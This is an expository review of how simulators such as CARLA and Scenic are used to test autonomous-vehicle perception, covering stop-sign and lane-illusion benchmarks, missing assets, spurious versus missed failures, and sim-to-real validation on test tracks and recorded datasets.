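The experiments so far used SqueezeDet, a detector from 2017, and also trained it on images from the game. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent detectors trained on ordinary photographs. In CARLA, a car drives towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and needs 25.55 metres to stop. By the time the car is that far from the sign, the average confidence of the five detectors should be at least 0.75.

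The researchers gave cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and its height three values each, and combined them with four levels of obstruction, for 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. In clear weather with nothing blocking the sign, the detectors met the requirement well before the car reached the stopping distance. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign, also in clear weather, their average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres. It passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away, too late to stop.

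The unobstructed run is a useful control because it shows that the detectors can recognise CARLA's stop sign, so the failure is not simply due to how the simulator draws it. The sun was about 23 degrees above the horizon in the ambulance run and 57 in the basic scenario, so the fairest comparison is with an unobstructed run at the lower sun angle, which is also among the 972.

Repeating the approach in small steps also showed that average confidence can fall as the distance shrinks. On a rainy night with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and passed 0.75 at about 12.55 metres. A vehicle that started braking at the first rise might release the brakes when confidence fell. A recorded drive could reveal the same drop, but nobody could repeat that drive with only the rain removed.

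### Shadows and reflections that look like lanes

Lane detectors have a particular difficulty, because roads are full of long, thin shapes that are not lane markings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, used CARLA to build a test collection around this problem, called LanEvil++. It contains 14 types of "illusion" in four groups:

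- Road damage covers cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails.
- Traffic obstruction covers pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the markings.
- Shadows come from street lights, fences, railings and wires.
- Reflections come from the sun, street lights and other vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues chose the illusion types based partly on US and British crash statistics and gave each type five levels of severity. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images without illusions and tested them on another 50,292 images, comparing scenes with and without an illusion. Accuracy is the share of lane points that a detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. F1 is stricter because it counts a lane as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct.

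They also tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about short video clips, and had ChatGPT score the answers. The table shows how many points each group of illusions took off the models' average score.

| Illusion | Accuracy, lane detectors | F1, lane detectors | Answer score, vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
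| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 | 2.9 |

Shadows reduced the lane detectors' accuracy more than any other illusion, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive. Reflections, however, reduced F1 more on average and in five of the seven detectors. The vision-language models' scores fell much less, but they are hard to compare with the detectors' scores because a model can describe a road reasonably well without locating the lane to within 20 pixels.

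Severity matters more than the averages suggest. The mildest level lowered the lane detectors' accuracy by 2.5 points and the most severe by 19.1, while the overall average drop was 5.3. If all five levels had equal weight, the three middle ones would have to average a 1.6-point drop, which is smaller than the drop at the mildest level. Mild images must therefore dominate the average, and the same detectors would show a larger average drop on a collection with more severe images.

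A detector that loses little accuracy when illusions are added can still be less accurate than one that loses more. SCNN lost the least accuracy (4.1 points) and GANet the most (7.5), but GANet was still 80.6% accurate with illusions, compared with 65.3% for SCNN.

The researchers then ran closed-loop tests. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system used in real cars, misread tyre marks and steered the simulated car into a wall. LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, failed in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without. A failure here meant that the car moved more than 0.285 metres off course within 2.5 seconds.

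### How realistic are the lane images?

Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the naturalness of 300 images, half of them generated and half real. The generated images averaged 3.89 out of 5, and the real ones averaged 3.98. Viewers had three seconds per image, and an image that looks natural to people may still be unusual input for a neural network.

The lane detector LaneATT, trained on simulated images from LanEvil++, reached F1 scores of 91.6, 69.3 and 89.2 on three sets of real images. Versions trained on the matching real images reached 96.8, 76.7 and 93.7, so training on simulated images lowered the scores by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

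In the other direction, the versions trained on real images scored only 48 to 58 on LanEvil++. The apparent gap is much larger here, partly because the test set is hard even for a detector trained on simulated images. A smaller version of LaneATT trained on LanEvil++ itself scored just 43 with illusions and 54 without. Unfamiliarity with simulated images also contributes, since additional training on LanEvil++ raised the real-image versions' scores by 9 to 15 points.

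The researchers also rebuilt four routes on a tabletop for small robots. A robot using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. The shadows in these runs were real, though the robot moved at only 0.2 metres per second.

### What the method suits

Position, distance, viewing angle and occlusion suit a simulator because they change an image through geometry, which works the same way for a real camera. An object of width W at distance d covers

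w = f · W / d

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The camera in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* produces images 1,920 pixels wide with a field of view of 90 degrees, which gives f = 960. A car 1.8 metres wide therefore covers 173 pixels at 10 metres and 35 pixels at 50 metres. A real camera with the same resolution and field of view would record the same widths, apart from lens distortion. The part of a stop sign that an ambulance hides likewise depends only on their shapes and positions. A simulator can therefore reproduce the size and overlap that make an object difficult to detect, although the detector's response also depends on the object's appearance.

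Simulators are also good for testing rare and dangerous arrangements, since a simulated crash uses only computing time. Staging a car that protrudes from a traffic island at the entrance to an elevated highway would put people at risk, but describing it in a program takes a few lines.

Engineers can test two versions of a network on exactly the same simulated scenes, so any difference in results comes from the networks. This requires a simulator that controls everything in the scene. Grand Theft Auto V lacks that control, since it added pedestrians that had not been requested.

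Images don't need to be labelled by hand when the simulator records the relevant fact. It can supply boxes around cars, as well as the distances, headings and times of day that Kim and colleagues used in their rules. But for LanEvil++, people still marked the lanes by hand. Two groups labelled every image, and a third checked the result.

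## What real-world visual variation can simulator parameters not reproduce?

Those experiments were possible because testers could control the scene, but the simulator's settings limit that control. A tester can move a car, repaint it or make it rain only if the simulator has a variable for the change and the assets to render the result.

A scenario program allows a set of scene descriptions, and the renderer turns each description into an image. Every sampler in VerifAI picks from this set, so a test can only use images that the renderer produces from these descriptions. Taking more samples covers the set more densely and adds new arrangements of the available objects, but no new shapes, materials or optical effects, because those come from the renderer.

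The library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for Grand Theft Auto V, for example, has 14 types of weather but only 13 fixed car shapes. Even a million scenes generated with it would contain only those 13 shapes.

A test can reveal a fault without reproducing a photograph exactly. If a detector mistakes any large orange object for a traffic cone, an orange saloon in the simulator can expose the fault, even if the vehicle it misidentifies on the road is an orange gritting lorry. Testing in the simulator can reveal a failure as long as its trigger appears in at least one image in R(S).

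### Thirteen car bodies, any number of images

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2% of the car bodies on real roads defeat a detector, and that the 13 bodies in the library are independent random draws from those roads. The chance that none of the 13 defeats the detector is

0.98^13 ≈ 0.77.

There is therefore a 77% chance that the library has no body that exposes the weakness, in which case the tester will miss it however many images they render. If every image showed a newly sampled body, the chance of missing the weakness in 1,000 images would be only about two in a billion.

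In the other 23% of cases, the test overstates the share of bodies that defeat the detector. With 13 bodies in the simulator, the measured share must be a multiple of 1/13, so it can never equal the true 2%. The probability that exactly one body defeats the detector is about 20%, and the tester then measures 7.7%, nearly four times the true share. Extra images only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong figure.

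The library would need 149 cars to have a 95% chance of including at least one body that the detector fails on. If the detector failed on only 0.2% of real car bodies, the library would need about 1,500 cars.

Assuming that the library's vehicle bodies are drawn at random overestimates the chance that it includes unusual vehicles, since modellers tend to choose common ones. The assumption underestimates the chance of finding a weakness that depends on a feature many cars share, such as dark paint, because a few bodies are then enough to reveal it. More images also help when the detector misses a body only from certain angles, provided that the body is in the library.

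### What CARLA can draw

As of April 2026, the newest release on CARLA's list of announcements was version 0.9.16, from September 2025. It draws its images with the game engine Unreal Engine 4. A separate version for Unreal Engine 5 came out in December 2024. CARLA's *Vehicle catalogue* for 0.9.16 lists 41 vehicles, and the one for the Unreal Engine 5 version lists 17.

| Vehicles | Version 0.9.16 (Unreal Engine 4) | Unreal Engine 5 version |
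|---|---|---|
| Cars | 25 | 11 |
| Vans | 4 | 2 |
| Trucks, including a mining vehicle | 4 | 3 |
| Buses | 1 | 1 |
| Motorcycles | 4 | 0 |
| Bicycles | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 17 |

With 25 independent bodies, the chance of missing the weakness in the illustration falls to 60%. However, three of the 25 cars are Dodge Chargers, and four other models appear in two versions each. Counting each model once leaves 19 bodies and raises the chance to 68%. The catalogue marks only seven of the 25 cars as having lights, which matters for tests at night.

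The weather in CARLA is more flexible than in Grand Theft Auto V. CARLA's source code contains 14 numerical weather controls, for cloud, rain, puddles, wetness, wind, dust, fog (three controls), the scattering of light in the air (three more), and the height and direction of the sun. The cloud and rain controls, for example, run from 0 to 100, so a tester can try a light drizzle as well as a downpour. But a tester can't use any of the controls to cover the road in snow, put mud on a car or dirty the lens.

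A weather setting may also affect only some of the sensors. According to Scenic's documentation for an earlier version of its CARLA library, cloud and rain affected only the colour camera. A lidar in such a simulation would return the same points in heavy rain as in dry weather.

New releases can add assets to CARLA's library. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, a 2025 announcement by the CARLA contributor MattRoweEAIF, introduces a wheelchair that most of the pedestrian models can use, partly to help prevent detectors from classifying wheelchair users as cyclists. A search limited to CARLA's own assets could not have found that error before this release, and can now find it only with this one wheelchair design.

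### Where the missing variation comes from

Simulators can lack whole objects that appear on real roads. CARLA's overview of its Unreal Engine 5 assets has groups for maps, vehicles, pedestrians and props such as benches, boxes, bins and debris, but no group for animals. Real pedestrians also carry ladders, push prams, wear costumes and hold umbrellas in front of their faces. To simulate a particular combination, a tester needs a model of it or a model whose parts the simulator can change separately.

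Dirt and wear change the appearance of objects already in the library. Car paint fades and chips, and workers patch roads with asphalt of a different shade. Since version 0.9.13, a program can replace an object's texture while the simulation is running, according to CARLA's release notes as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. A program could therefore make a car look muddy in principle, but somebody has to supply the image of the mud. The Unreal Engine 5 version added potholes, speed bumps and uneven road surfaces in its remodelled town.

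Glare arises in the camera as well as in the scene, because a camera records brightness only up to a limit. If the exposure assigns the highest pixel value, 255, to a brightness of 100 units, a jacket at 120 units and the sky behind it at 300 both come out as 255, and the jacket's outline disappears. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which can wash out parts of the picture far from the sun. CARLA's weather controls can set the sun's position, but they have no setting for scratches or grease on the glass.

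Reflections depend on objects outside the camera's view. A shop window can show a bus that is behind the camera, so the renderer has to include the bus, reflect it correctly and give the window the right material. If any of these is missing, moving the window won't reproduce the reflection.

Unlike rain in the air, a drop on the lens bends the light and blurs one patch of the image, often for many frames in a row. Since version 0.9.14, CARLA has added effects to the rendered image in rainy and dusty weather. But its rain control is a single number for the amount of rain, so a tester cannot request one large drop that covers a distant pedestrian.

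Camera images also contain noise because the number of photons that reach a pixel varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. A pixel that averages 10,000 photons typically varies by about 100, or 1%. At night, a pixel that averages 25 photons typically varies by about 5, or 20%, which can hide the edge of a dark coat. A renderer that computes only the average brightness leaves this noise out unless another program adds it.

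Even a fixed conversion from light to pixel values can matter. Version 0.9.15 of CARLA changed its gamma, a number in that conversion, from 2.4 back to 2.2. Under the usual formula,

pixel value = 255 · L^(1/γ),

where L is the brightness as a share of the maximum and γ is the gamma. For a dark surface with L = 0.02, the value falls from 50 to 43. A tester who keeps the default setting sees only one of these two versions of the scene, whereas real vehicles have cameras with different lenses, sensors and image processing.

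Real conditions are also correlated. Suppose it rains in 10% of real scenes, and pedestrians with umbrellas appear in half of the rainy scenes but only 1% of the dry ones. Rain and umbrellas occur together in 5% of all scenes. A program that samples rain and umbrellas independently, each at its correct overall frequency (10% and 5.9%), combines them in only 0.59% of scenes.

Sampling each parameter independently also creates combinations that rarely or never occur. In CARLA, rain and road wetness are separate controls, so a random sampler can produce a downpour on a dry road. A Scenic program can link the two variables in a line or two, but only if the engineer thinks to do so. Rain also changes how people dress, which drivers turn on their lights and how dirty the camera lens gets.

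### Failures in photographs

*CODA* (2022) is a dataset of 1,500 real driving scenes selected for their unusual objects, such as a dog crossing a street. Each scene contains four of these objects on average, and they come from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. This measure normally averages the share of objects found over several thresholds for how closely the boxes must match, so it is stricter than the recall used so far. An open-world detector, designed to find objects outside its training categories, also failed to identify the new objects reliably.

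The dataset shows that real recordings contain objects outside a fixed list, and that detectors can fail on them. But the figure does not mean that detectors miss nearly nine out of ten objects on ordinary roads, because the researchers selected difficult scenes and many standard detectors have no category for a dog. The results are also from 2022, and current detectors may perform differently.

*CODA* is limited to what a camera happened to record. Testers cannot move a dog in one of its images two metres to the left, or remove it, to check whether the detector's other errors disappear. A simulator allows both changes, but only after someone has built a model of the dog.

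Testers also cannot use the assets in CARLA's version 0.9.16 catalogue to reproduce the situation in the US investigation into Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. The catalogue contains one bus, a Mitsubishi model whose doors do not open, and no school bus with a folding stop sign. The robotaxis' error may have been in planning rather than perception, but a closed-loop test of planning would also need a school bus.

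Crash statistics are less useful for deciding what to add to a simulator. Chakra's 2022 survey, *Exiting the Simulation*, attributes many of the fatal crashes of automated vehicles to perception failures. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) cites 956 crashes of Tesla cars in Autopilot mode between 2018 and 2023, 29 of them fatal. An engineer extending a simulator would also need to know what the camera recorded before each crash, which a total doesn't include.

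### Missed failures and spurious failures

A missed failure is a real-world failure that no test in the simulator can reveal. The detector F fails on some photographs in I(s), but nothing in R(S) triggers the same fault. This usually happens because the simulator lacks something, such as an object, material or camera effect. Missed failures don't appear in the test results, so a detector with the weakness can get the same score as one without it.

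With a spurious failure, F fails on the rendered image R(s) but not on photographs of the corresponding real situation. The cause is something that the simulator adds or gets wrong. CARLA's release notes contain several possible sources:

- Version 0.9.11 fixed a bug that produced false sun reflections on Windows. A detector could have reported an object where there was only a rendering error.
- Version 0.9.10 corrected objects with missing or wrong labels. In a test that relied on those labels, a program could mark a correct answer as an error.
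- Version 0.10.0 turned off motion blur at resolutions below 1080p, where it had caused visible defects.

Unrealistic combinations of simulator parameters can also cause failures. A detector may fail in a downpour on a dry road because it has learned to associate rain with wet asphalt. An engineer can learn something about the network from this failure, but it has no real counterpart if the combination never occurs.

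Active search can make spurious failures more common. If the simulator renders a false reflection at one sun angle and the detector fails there every time, VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler can concentrate on that angle and return hundreds of examples of the same rendering bug.

Testers can investigate a spurious failure because they have an image to inspect and a scene description to try out on a real road, but they have neither for a missed failure. Spurious failures waste engineers' time, and retraining on them can teach a network the renderer's defects. Missed failures are still present in the vehicle when it goes onto the road.

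A simulator can have many rendering errors and also lack many objects that appear on real roads. Fixing a bug in how it renders reflections removes spurious failures, but doesn't add a missing object such as a dog. Shimanuki and colleagues reviewed 110 studies on identifying or generating unusual driving situations. They list the gap between simulation and reality and the realism of the scenarios among the limitations that researchers acknowledge.

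### Causes without a column

Missing variables also affect how engineers explain the failures they find. Suppose one of the 13 cars in the library has a roof rack, and the detector fails on cars with roof racks. The error table records model, colour, background, position and viewing angle, so an analysis would attribute the failures to that car's model. The model does predict the failures in the simulator, but the analysis wouldn't identify the roof rack as the cause.

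More rows wouldn't help because the mesh is fixed. The rack always appears with the same wheels, windows and bumper, so no set of images from this library can separate their effects. If an engineer retrained the detector on more pictures of that model, it could still fail on other cars with racks. For the same reason, the nine variations that Fremont and colleagues tried could not isolate which part of the car's body caused the network's errors.

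An unlisted cause can also be mistaken for a listed one if the two vary together. In the TaxiNet study, for example, the data had a column for the time of day but none for the aircraft's shadow, which moves as the day passes. When an unlisted cause varies independently of all the columns, its effects look random. The pedestrians that the game added to Kim and colleagues' junction scenes may be such a cause.

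The table contains no evidence about a cause that never varies. For example, if every image comes from the same clean virtual lens, the table cannot show whether a dirty lens makes failures more likely.

Testers can add variables to the analysis afterwards. For example, a program could calculate the share of pixels at the maximum value in each image, and an analysis could then link failures to overexposure. But this works only if someone suspects overexposure and the images vary in it. Methods that group similar failures by scene variables alone have the same limit, as does scene-graph coverage, which counts only what the graph contains.

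### Larger libraries and procedural models

The most direct remedy is to add assets, which can bring in new shapes, clothes and kinds of object, but this takes work. CARLA's *Content authoring* guide describes modelling detailed vehicles as highly complex and refers users to online collections of ready-made models, some free. A user still has to rig the model, which means connecting its movable parts to a skeleton, and import it into the engine.

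CARLA's own library grows slowly. Version 0.9.15 added a heavy goods vehicle, and version 0.9.16 added three trees and the wheelchair. In the earlier illustration, using 149 independent car bodies instead of 25 would reduce the chance of missing the weakness from 60% to 5%. But with 149 bodies, the chance of missing a weakness that affects only 0.2% of bodies would still be 74%.

Choosing vehicle models deliberately is more efficient than choosing them at random. A hearse, a convertible and a car with a trailer probably add more to a test than three more hatchbacks, although the tester has to guess which differences affect the detector.

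Procedural modelling replaces some of the handwork with rules. A procedural rust material, for instance, calculates a pattern from a few numbers, such as the amount, colour and grain of the rust. Once written, the rule can produce any number of rusty doors with new surfaces, rather than rearranging existing ones. The work lies in writing the rule and checking the results against real rust. No setting will produce flaking paint if the rule cannot represent it.

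CARLA (2023) describes a tool in version 0.9.15 that creates buildings by combining façade blocks with adjustable parameters, and promises "infinite variations on building styles". The number of variations is a poor measure of how much they differ. With ten blocks each for the ground floor, the middle and the roof, such a tool could assemble 1,000 façades, but all of them would use the same 30 blocks. If none of those blocks is made of mirrored glass, no façade will reflect an approaching car.

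SqueezeDet's precision was much lower when Fremont and colleagues varied the background as well as the car, which is some evidence that varied surroundings matter. They moved the car around an existing game world, so the result supports testing with more backgrounds but does not show that procedurally generated ones would expose the same errors as real streets.

### Why random textures add diversity but not realism

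Domain randomisation avoids having to model real surfaces by choosing colours, textures, lighting and camera positions at random, often from ranges far wider than those on real roads. A car might be covered in a chequerboard pattern or coloured noise. This takes little work once a simulator can replace textures automatically, as CARLA can.

Researchers developed the method mainly for training. If a car's texture changes at random from one image to the next, the network can't use it to identify the object and has to rely more on shape. A real car may then look like one more variation. The training images don't need to be realistic, as long as the trained network works on photographs.

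Testers want to know which real conditions cause failures, so simulated images need to be realistic as well as diverse. If a program drew all car colours with equal probability, pink and lime green cars would be about as common as grey ones. The images would be more diverse than real traffic but less realistic, so Fremont and colleagues based their default colours on statistics for real cars.

The gap is much larger for textures. A texture of 100 × 100 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 30,000 numbers. If each number is chosen independently at random, the result looks like television static, and the chance of producing mud is practically zero. Mud gathers behind the wheels, thins out towards the windows and dulls the paint. Random sampling does not favour any of these patterns, so drawing more textures is no practical help.

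Randomisation therefore enlarges R(S), but mostly with images that resemble no real photograph. A failure on a chequered car may thus be spurious, and passing on 1,000 random textures does not establish that the detector can handle a muddy car. Such tests can still be useful for comparing how strongly two networks depend on texture, but this comparison does not estimate their failures on the road.

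### Digital twins and better engines

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular place. The digital twin tool in CARLA 0.9.15 generates one from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and fills it with roads, buildings and vegetation. This widens the range of road layouts and preserves some real correlations. For example, a twin of a real street keeps its compass direction, so a simulation can place the setting sun at the end of the street on the correct days of the year.

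The appearance of a digital twin built from a street map is mostly invented. In the 2025 announcement, MattRoweEAIF promises a second version of the tool that also uses terrain data and fills in missing geometry from templates. A building can then stand in its real position but have a template façade. Whether that façade reflects the sun into the camera depends on its material, which a street map rarely records. Generating the map may take only a few clicks, as MattRoweEAIF claims, but making the twin look like the actual street requires photographs or further modelling.

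A better engine changes how the simulator draws its existing assets. In *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (2024), MattRoweEAIF describes the move to the new engine as a major improvement in the realism of camera images. The engine's Lumen system calculates lighting, including light that bounces between surfaces, and Nanite handles very detailed meshes. These can add optical effects that the old engine could not draw, so they enlarge R(S) even when the scene descriptions stay the same. However, the claim about realism is the developers' own assessment, and images that look better to people do not necessarily produce more realistic errors in a detector.

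The new engine also has a smaller library, which currently contains 11 cars instead of 25, and two maps, one of which is an open-cast mine. With fewer cars, the chance in the earlier illustration that none of the car bodies exposes the weakness rises from 60% to 80%. The library has no bicycles, so a tester who wants better lighting on a cyclist at dusk has to import a bicycle model.

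## Do failures found in simulation recur in the real world?

VerifAI's error table doesn't show which of its failures are spurious. To find out, an engineer has to test the system in the corresponding real situation. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 at GoMentum Station, a test site for automated vehicles in Concord, California, using a scene with a crossing pedestrian and the 2.5-metre safety rule.

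### The hesitating pedestrian

The researchers scanned the site with lidar and cameras, built a 3D mesh from the scans and textured it with tens of thousands of photographs. They loaded the result into the LGSVL simulator. Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from Baidu, drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program varied three parameters: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and how long they stay stopped (1 to 3 seconds).

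1. VerifAI simulated 1,294 combinations, of which 2% broke the rule.
2. The researchers plotted the scores and picked seven cases. Two were unsafe (F1 and F2), three were safe but had parameters close to those of unsafe cases (M1 to M3), and two had only safe neighbours (S1 and S2). They left out a group of failures with long waiting times, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce.
3. On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically after the right delay, so a person started it when a countdown ended.
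4. They ran each case two to five times, for a total of 23 runs. Preparation took about eight people half a day, and a session of about 25 runs took another half.

| Case | Simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Unsafe track runs | Closest distances on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | unsafe | 2.23 m | 2 of 4 | 2.06–6.19 m |
| F2 | unsafe | 1.91 m | 3 of 4 | 1.58–3.24 m |
| M1 | safe | 4.05 m | 0 of 2 | 7.20–7.89 m |
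| M2 | safe | 4.78 m | 0 of 5 | 3.40–14.38 m |
| M3 | safe | 5.85 m | 1 of 3 | 1.94–6.36 m |
| S1 | safe | 5.45 m | 0 of 3 | 2.79–8.50 m |
| S2 | safe | 5.95 m | 0 of 2 | 6.36–9.00 m |

Fremont and colleagues summarise these results by reporting that 62.5% of unsafe simulated test cases were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of safe ones were also safe. These often-cited percentages are based on runs rather than test cases. The 62.5% is five of the eight runs of F1 and F2, and the 93.3% is 14 of the 15 runs of the other five cases.

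### How much the percentages support

The 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% is about 24% to 91% if the eight runs are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the runs repeated only two cases with the same car, junction and dummy.

Both cases that the simulator judged unsafe, F1 and F2, broke the rule at least once on the track, and so did one of the other five. If the simulator's verdicts were unrelated to the track results, the chance that the three failing cases would include both F1 and F2 would be 5/35, or about 14%. The result favours the simulator, but luck could also explain it.

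Although 93.3% of track runs were safe when the simulated case was safe, most real violations could still come from cases that passed in simulation, because nearly all simulated cases passed. If the track rates applied to 1,000 sampled cases, the 20 unsafe ones would produce about 12 unsafe track runs, and the 980 safe ones about 65. This calculation probably overstates the violations from safe cases, since three of the five tested on the track were chosen for being close to failures, but one violation in 15 runs is too little data to say by how much.

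The study is even weaker evidence about perception. Apollo detected obstacles with neural networks that processed lidar data, so coat colour and camera glare did not affect whether it detected the dummy. Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe runs and attributed only one to perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. They attributed four runs to planning, where Apollo switched back and forth between giving way and overtaking, and one to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

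These causes are hypotheses, and the researchers list them only for the track runs. So a failure could count as recurring even if the car broke the rule for different reasons in simulation and on the track. The study offers some evidence that simulation can find timings that are difficult for a driving system, but hardly any evidence about camera images.

### Same settings, different paths

The dummy's imprecise timing caused part of the difference between simulation and track. To remove this cause, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual parameters from recordings of four track runs and re-simulated each run five times with identical settings. They compared the car's paths using two measures.

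The Skorokhod distance is the largest deviation between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. If two paths are identical except at one point, where they are 1 metre apart, the distance is 1. It is also 1 if one path runs 1 second behind the other throughout. Dynamic time warping averages the deviation over the whole path, so a single stray point has little effect.

The Skorokhod distance between the track runs and their simulations averaged 5.05 to 10.88, depending on the run, and the averaged measure was 0.90 to 1.39. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. Apollo also would not start from the real car's position, so the researchers moved the simulated car slightly.

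If the Skorokhod distance between the simulated and real paths could never exceed a known limit, any test that passed in simulation by a larger margin would also pass on the track. But the largest margin among the seven simulated cases was 3.45 metres, and the smallest of the four distances was 5.05 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation is not yet accurate enough for such guarantees.

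The five simulations of one run had identical setups but still differed from each other, with average Skorokhod distances of 1.11 to 3.67. LGSVL is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A simulated failure may therefore not recur in a second simulation, and a tester should repeat the simulation a few times before booking a test track.

### Searching recordings for the failing scene

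A track test requires staging every scene. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching existing recordings instead. An engineer describes the scene where the system failed in simulation as a Scenic program, retrieves all the real images that match it, and runs the perception system on them. If the errors appear on those images too, the failure is probably not an artifact of the simulation.

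The method needs an exact definition of a match. Each recorded image has a label that lists the objects in it and their features, such as position and heading. Essentially, a label matches a program if the program could have generated that scene. The definition is looser in two ways. The image may contain extra objects, so a program for two cars also matches a street with three. Features that only the program or only the label contains do not count. Formally, a label l matches a program P if P can generate a scene l′ and there is a pairing C, which assigns a different object in l to each object in l′, such that

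value of f for o = value of f for C(o)

for every object o in l′ and every feature f that both l′ and l record.

Take a program that asks for a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and outside any junction. The algorithm checks a label like this:

1. It picks a possible pairing between the program's cars and those in the label.
2. It sorts the features by dependency, as Scenic does when it generates a scene. The ego vehicle's position comes first, then its heading, then the other car's position and heading.
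3. It turns the first feature into a formula: "this position lies on the road, and it equals the position in the label". A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then checks the formula.
4. If a solution exists, the algorithm fixes the feature at its labelled value and moves on to the next. If not, it abandons the pairing and tries another.
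5. When every feature fits, it checks the program's `require` statements, here that the other car is outside the junction.

Measuring a few distances would be enough for this example, but Scenic programs can also contain random values that the labels don't record. The parked-car program, for instance, first picks a point on the kerb and then places the car beside it. The solver must check whether some point on the kerb would put the car at its labelled position.

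Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 Boston images from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. Each image had at most four objects. For comparison, three people searched the same images by hand, and the researchers counted only the matches all three agreed on.

| Scenario | Matches, people | Matches, algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing the ego vehicle or side-on to it | 42 | 58 |
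| Two vehicles in a junction, driving across the ego vehicle's path | 5 | 7 |
| Ego vehicle driving against the traffic, with another vehicle within 10 metres | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane to the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on, as well as 16 additional pedestrian images and four other additional images. Eight of the additional pedestrian images were wrong because of errors in the nuScenes labels, which for example placed a pedestrian in the junction when the photograph showed them on the pavement. The remaining 12 additional images were correct.

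The algorithm was not clearly faster than the people, who needed about an hour. It took 7 minutes on one scenario, 40 on another, and at least 7 on each of the remaining three, for a total of at least 68 minutes. Its advantage is that it can search unattended.

### What a match leaves open

The labels in this experiment included only position, heading and class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". The definition ignores features missing from the labels, so a program for a car in the rain at midnight would match a photograph of the same arrangement in sunshine at noon. The search would therefore return photographs that fit the geometry in s but not necessarily its weather or colours, so they might lie outside I(s).

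Limited labels matter most for failures that depend on appearance. An engineer checking whether orange cars distract a detector from traffic cones in real photographs might search for cars behind cones and get 50 images, none containing an orange car. Even if the detector passed on all 50, orange cars could still distract it. Richer labels, such as car color, would help, and the search algorithm can use them, but someone has to record them first.

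Rare scenes also produce few matches. If a detector failed on 20% of real scenes of a certain kind and the search found two of them, it would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of passing both. With no matches, as in the cut-in scenario, the engineer can't tell whether the failure recurs in the real world, but does know which scene to record next.

The experiments tested only retrieval. Kim and colleagues did not run a perception system on the matching images, so their results do not show whether any simulated failure persists in real data.

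*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to video. A video matches if its road users start and behave as the program allows for a minimum number of consecutive frames. Suppose a program makes the ego vehicle change lanes when an obstacle is closer than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres. With the obstacle 20 metres away, only staying in the lane fits the program. At 10 metres, both staying and changing lanes fit, because the threshold could be above or below 10. The algorithm translates each behaviour into a state machine, a diagram of permitted steps, and tracks every state still consistent with the recording.

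The researchers tested four scenarios with five nuScenes videos each. Their algorithm was right for 16 of the 20 videos, compared with 12 for the vision-language model GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. It took about 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude 3.5. The algorithm had an advantage because it received labels, while the models had to interpret the video and got credit for an answer only if they also identified the objects involved. Newer models have since replaced both.

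The algorithm's errors came from labels that another neural network had predicted. In one video, a car turned left, but its label switched from a left turn to a right turn. Search time grows roughly linearly with video length but exponentially with the number of objects, since eight objects can be paired in 8! = 40,320 ways. Searches with eight objects exceeded the 10-second limit. Like the 2021 study, this one tested retrieval and did not test whether failures persist in the real world.

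### The same small car in two worlds

With small vehicles, researchers can repeat a test many times in both simulation and reality. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16 scale Donkey Car, an open-source model car, with its digital twin. Three neural networks steered the car around a track without traffic, and the virtual camera's settings matched those of the real one.

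The networks' steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable in the two environments, but the cars' paths differed. Testing a simulator only on single images can miss such differences, because small errors can add up in a closed loop. Stocco and colleagues then ran 642 simulations with corrupted images and with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. The simulations underestimated failures from corrupted images, which were more frequent and more severe on the physical car, but overestimated the number of failures from adversarial examples.

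The physical car could not measure its own position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues used another network to estimate it from the camera images. They had trained this network on simulated images restyled to look real. Some of the measured difference in paths could therefore be estimation error.

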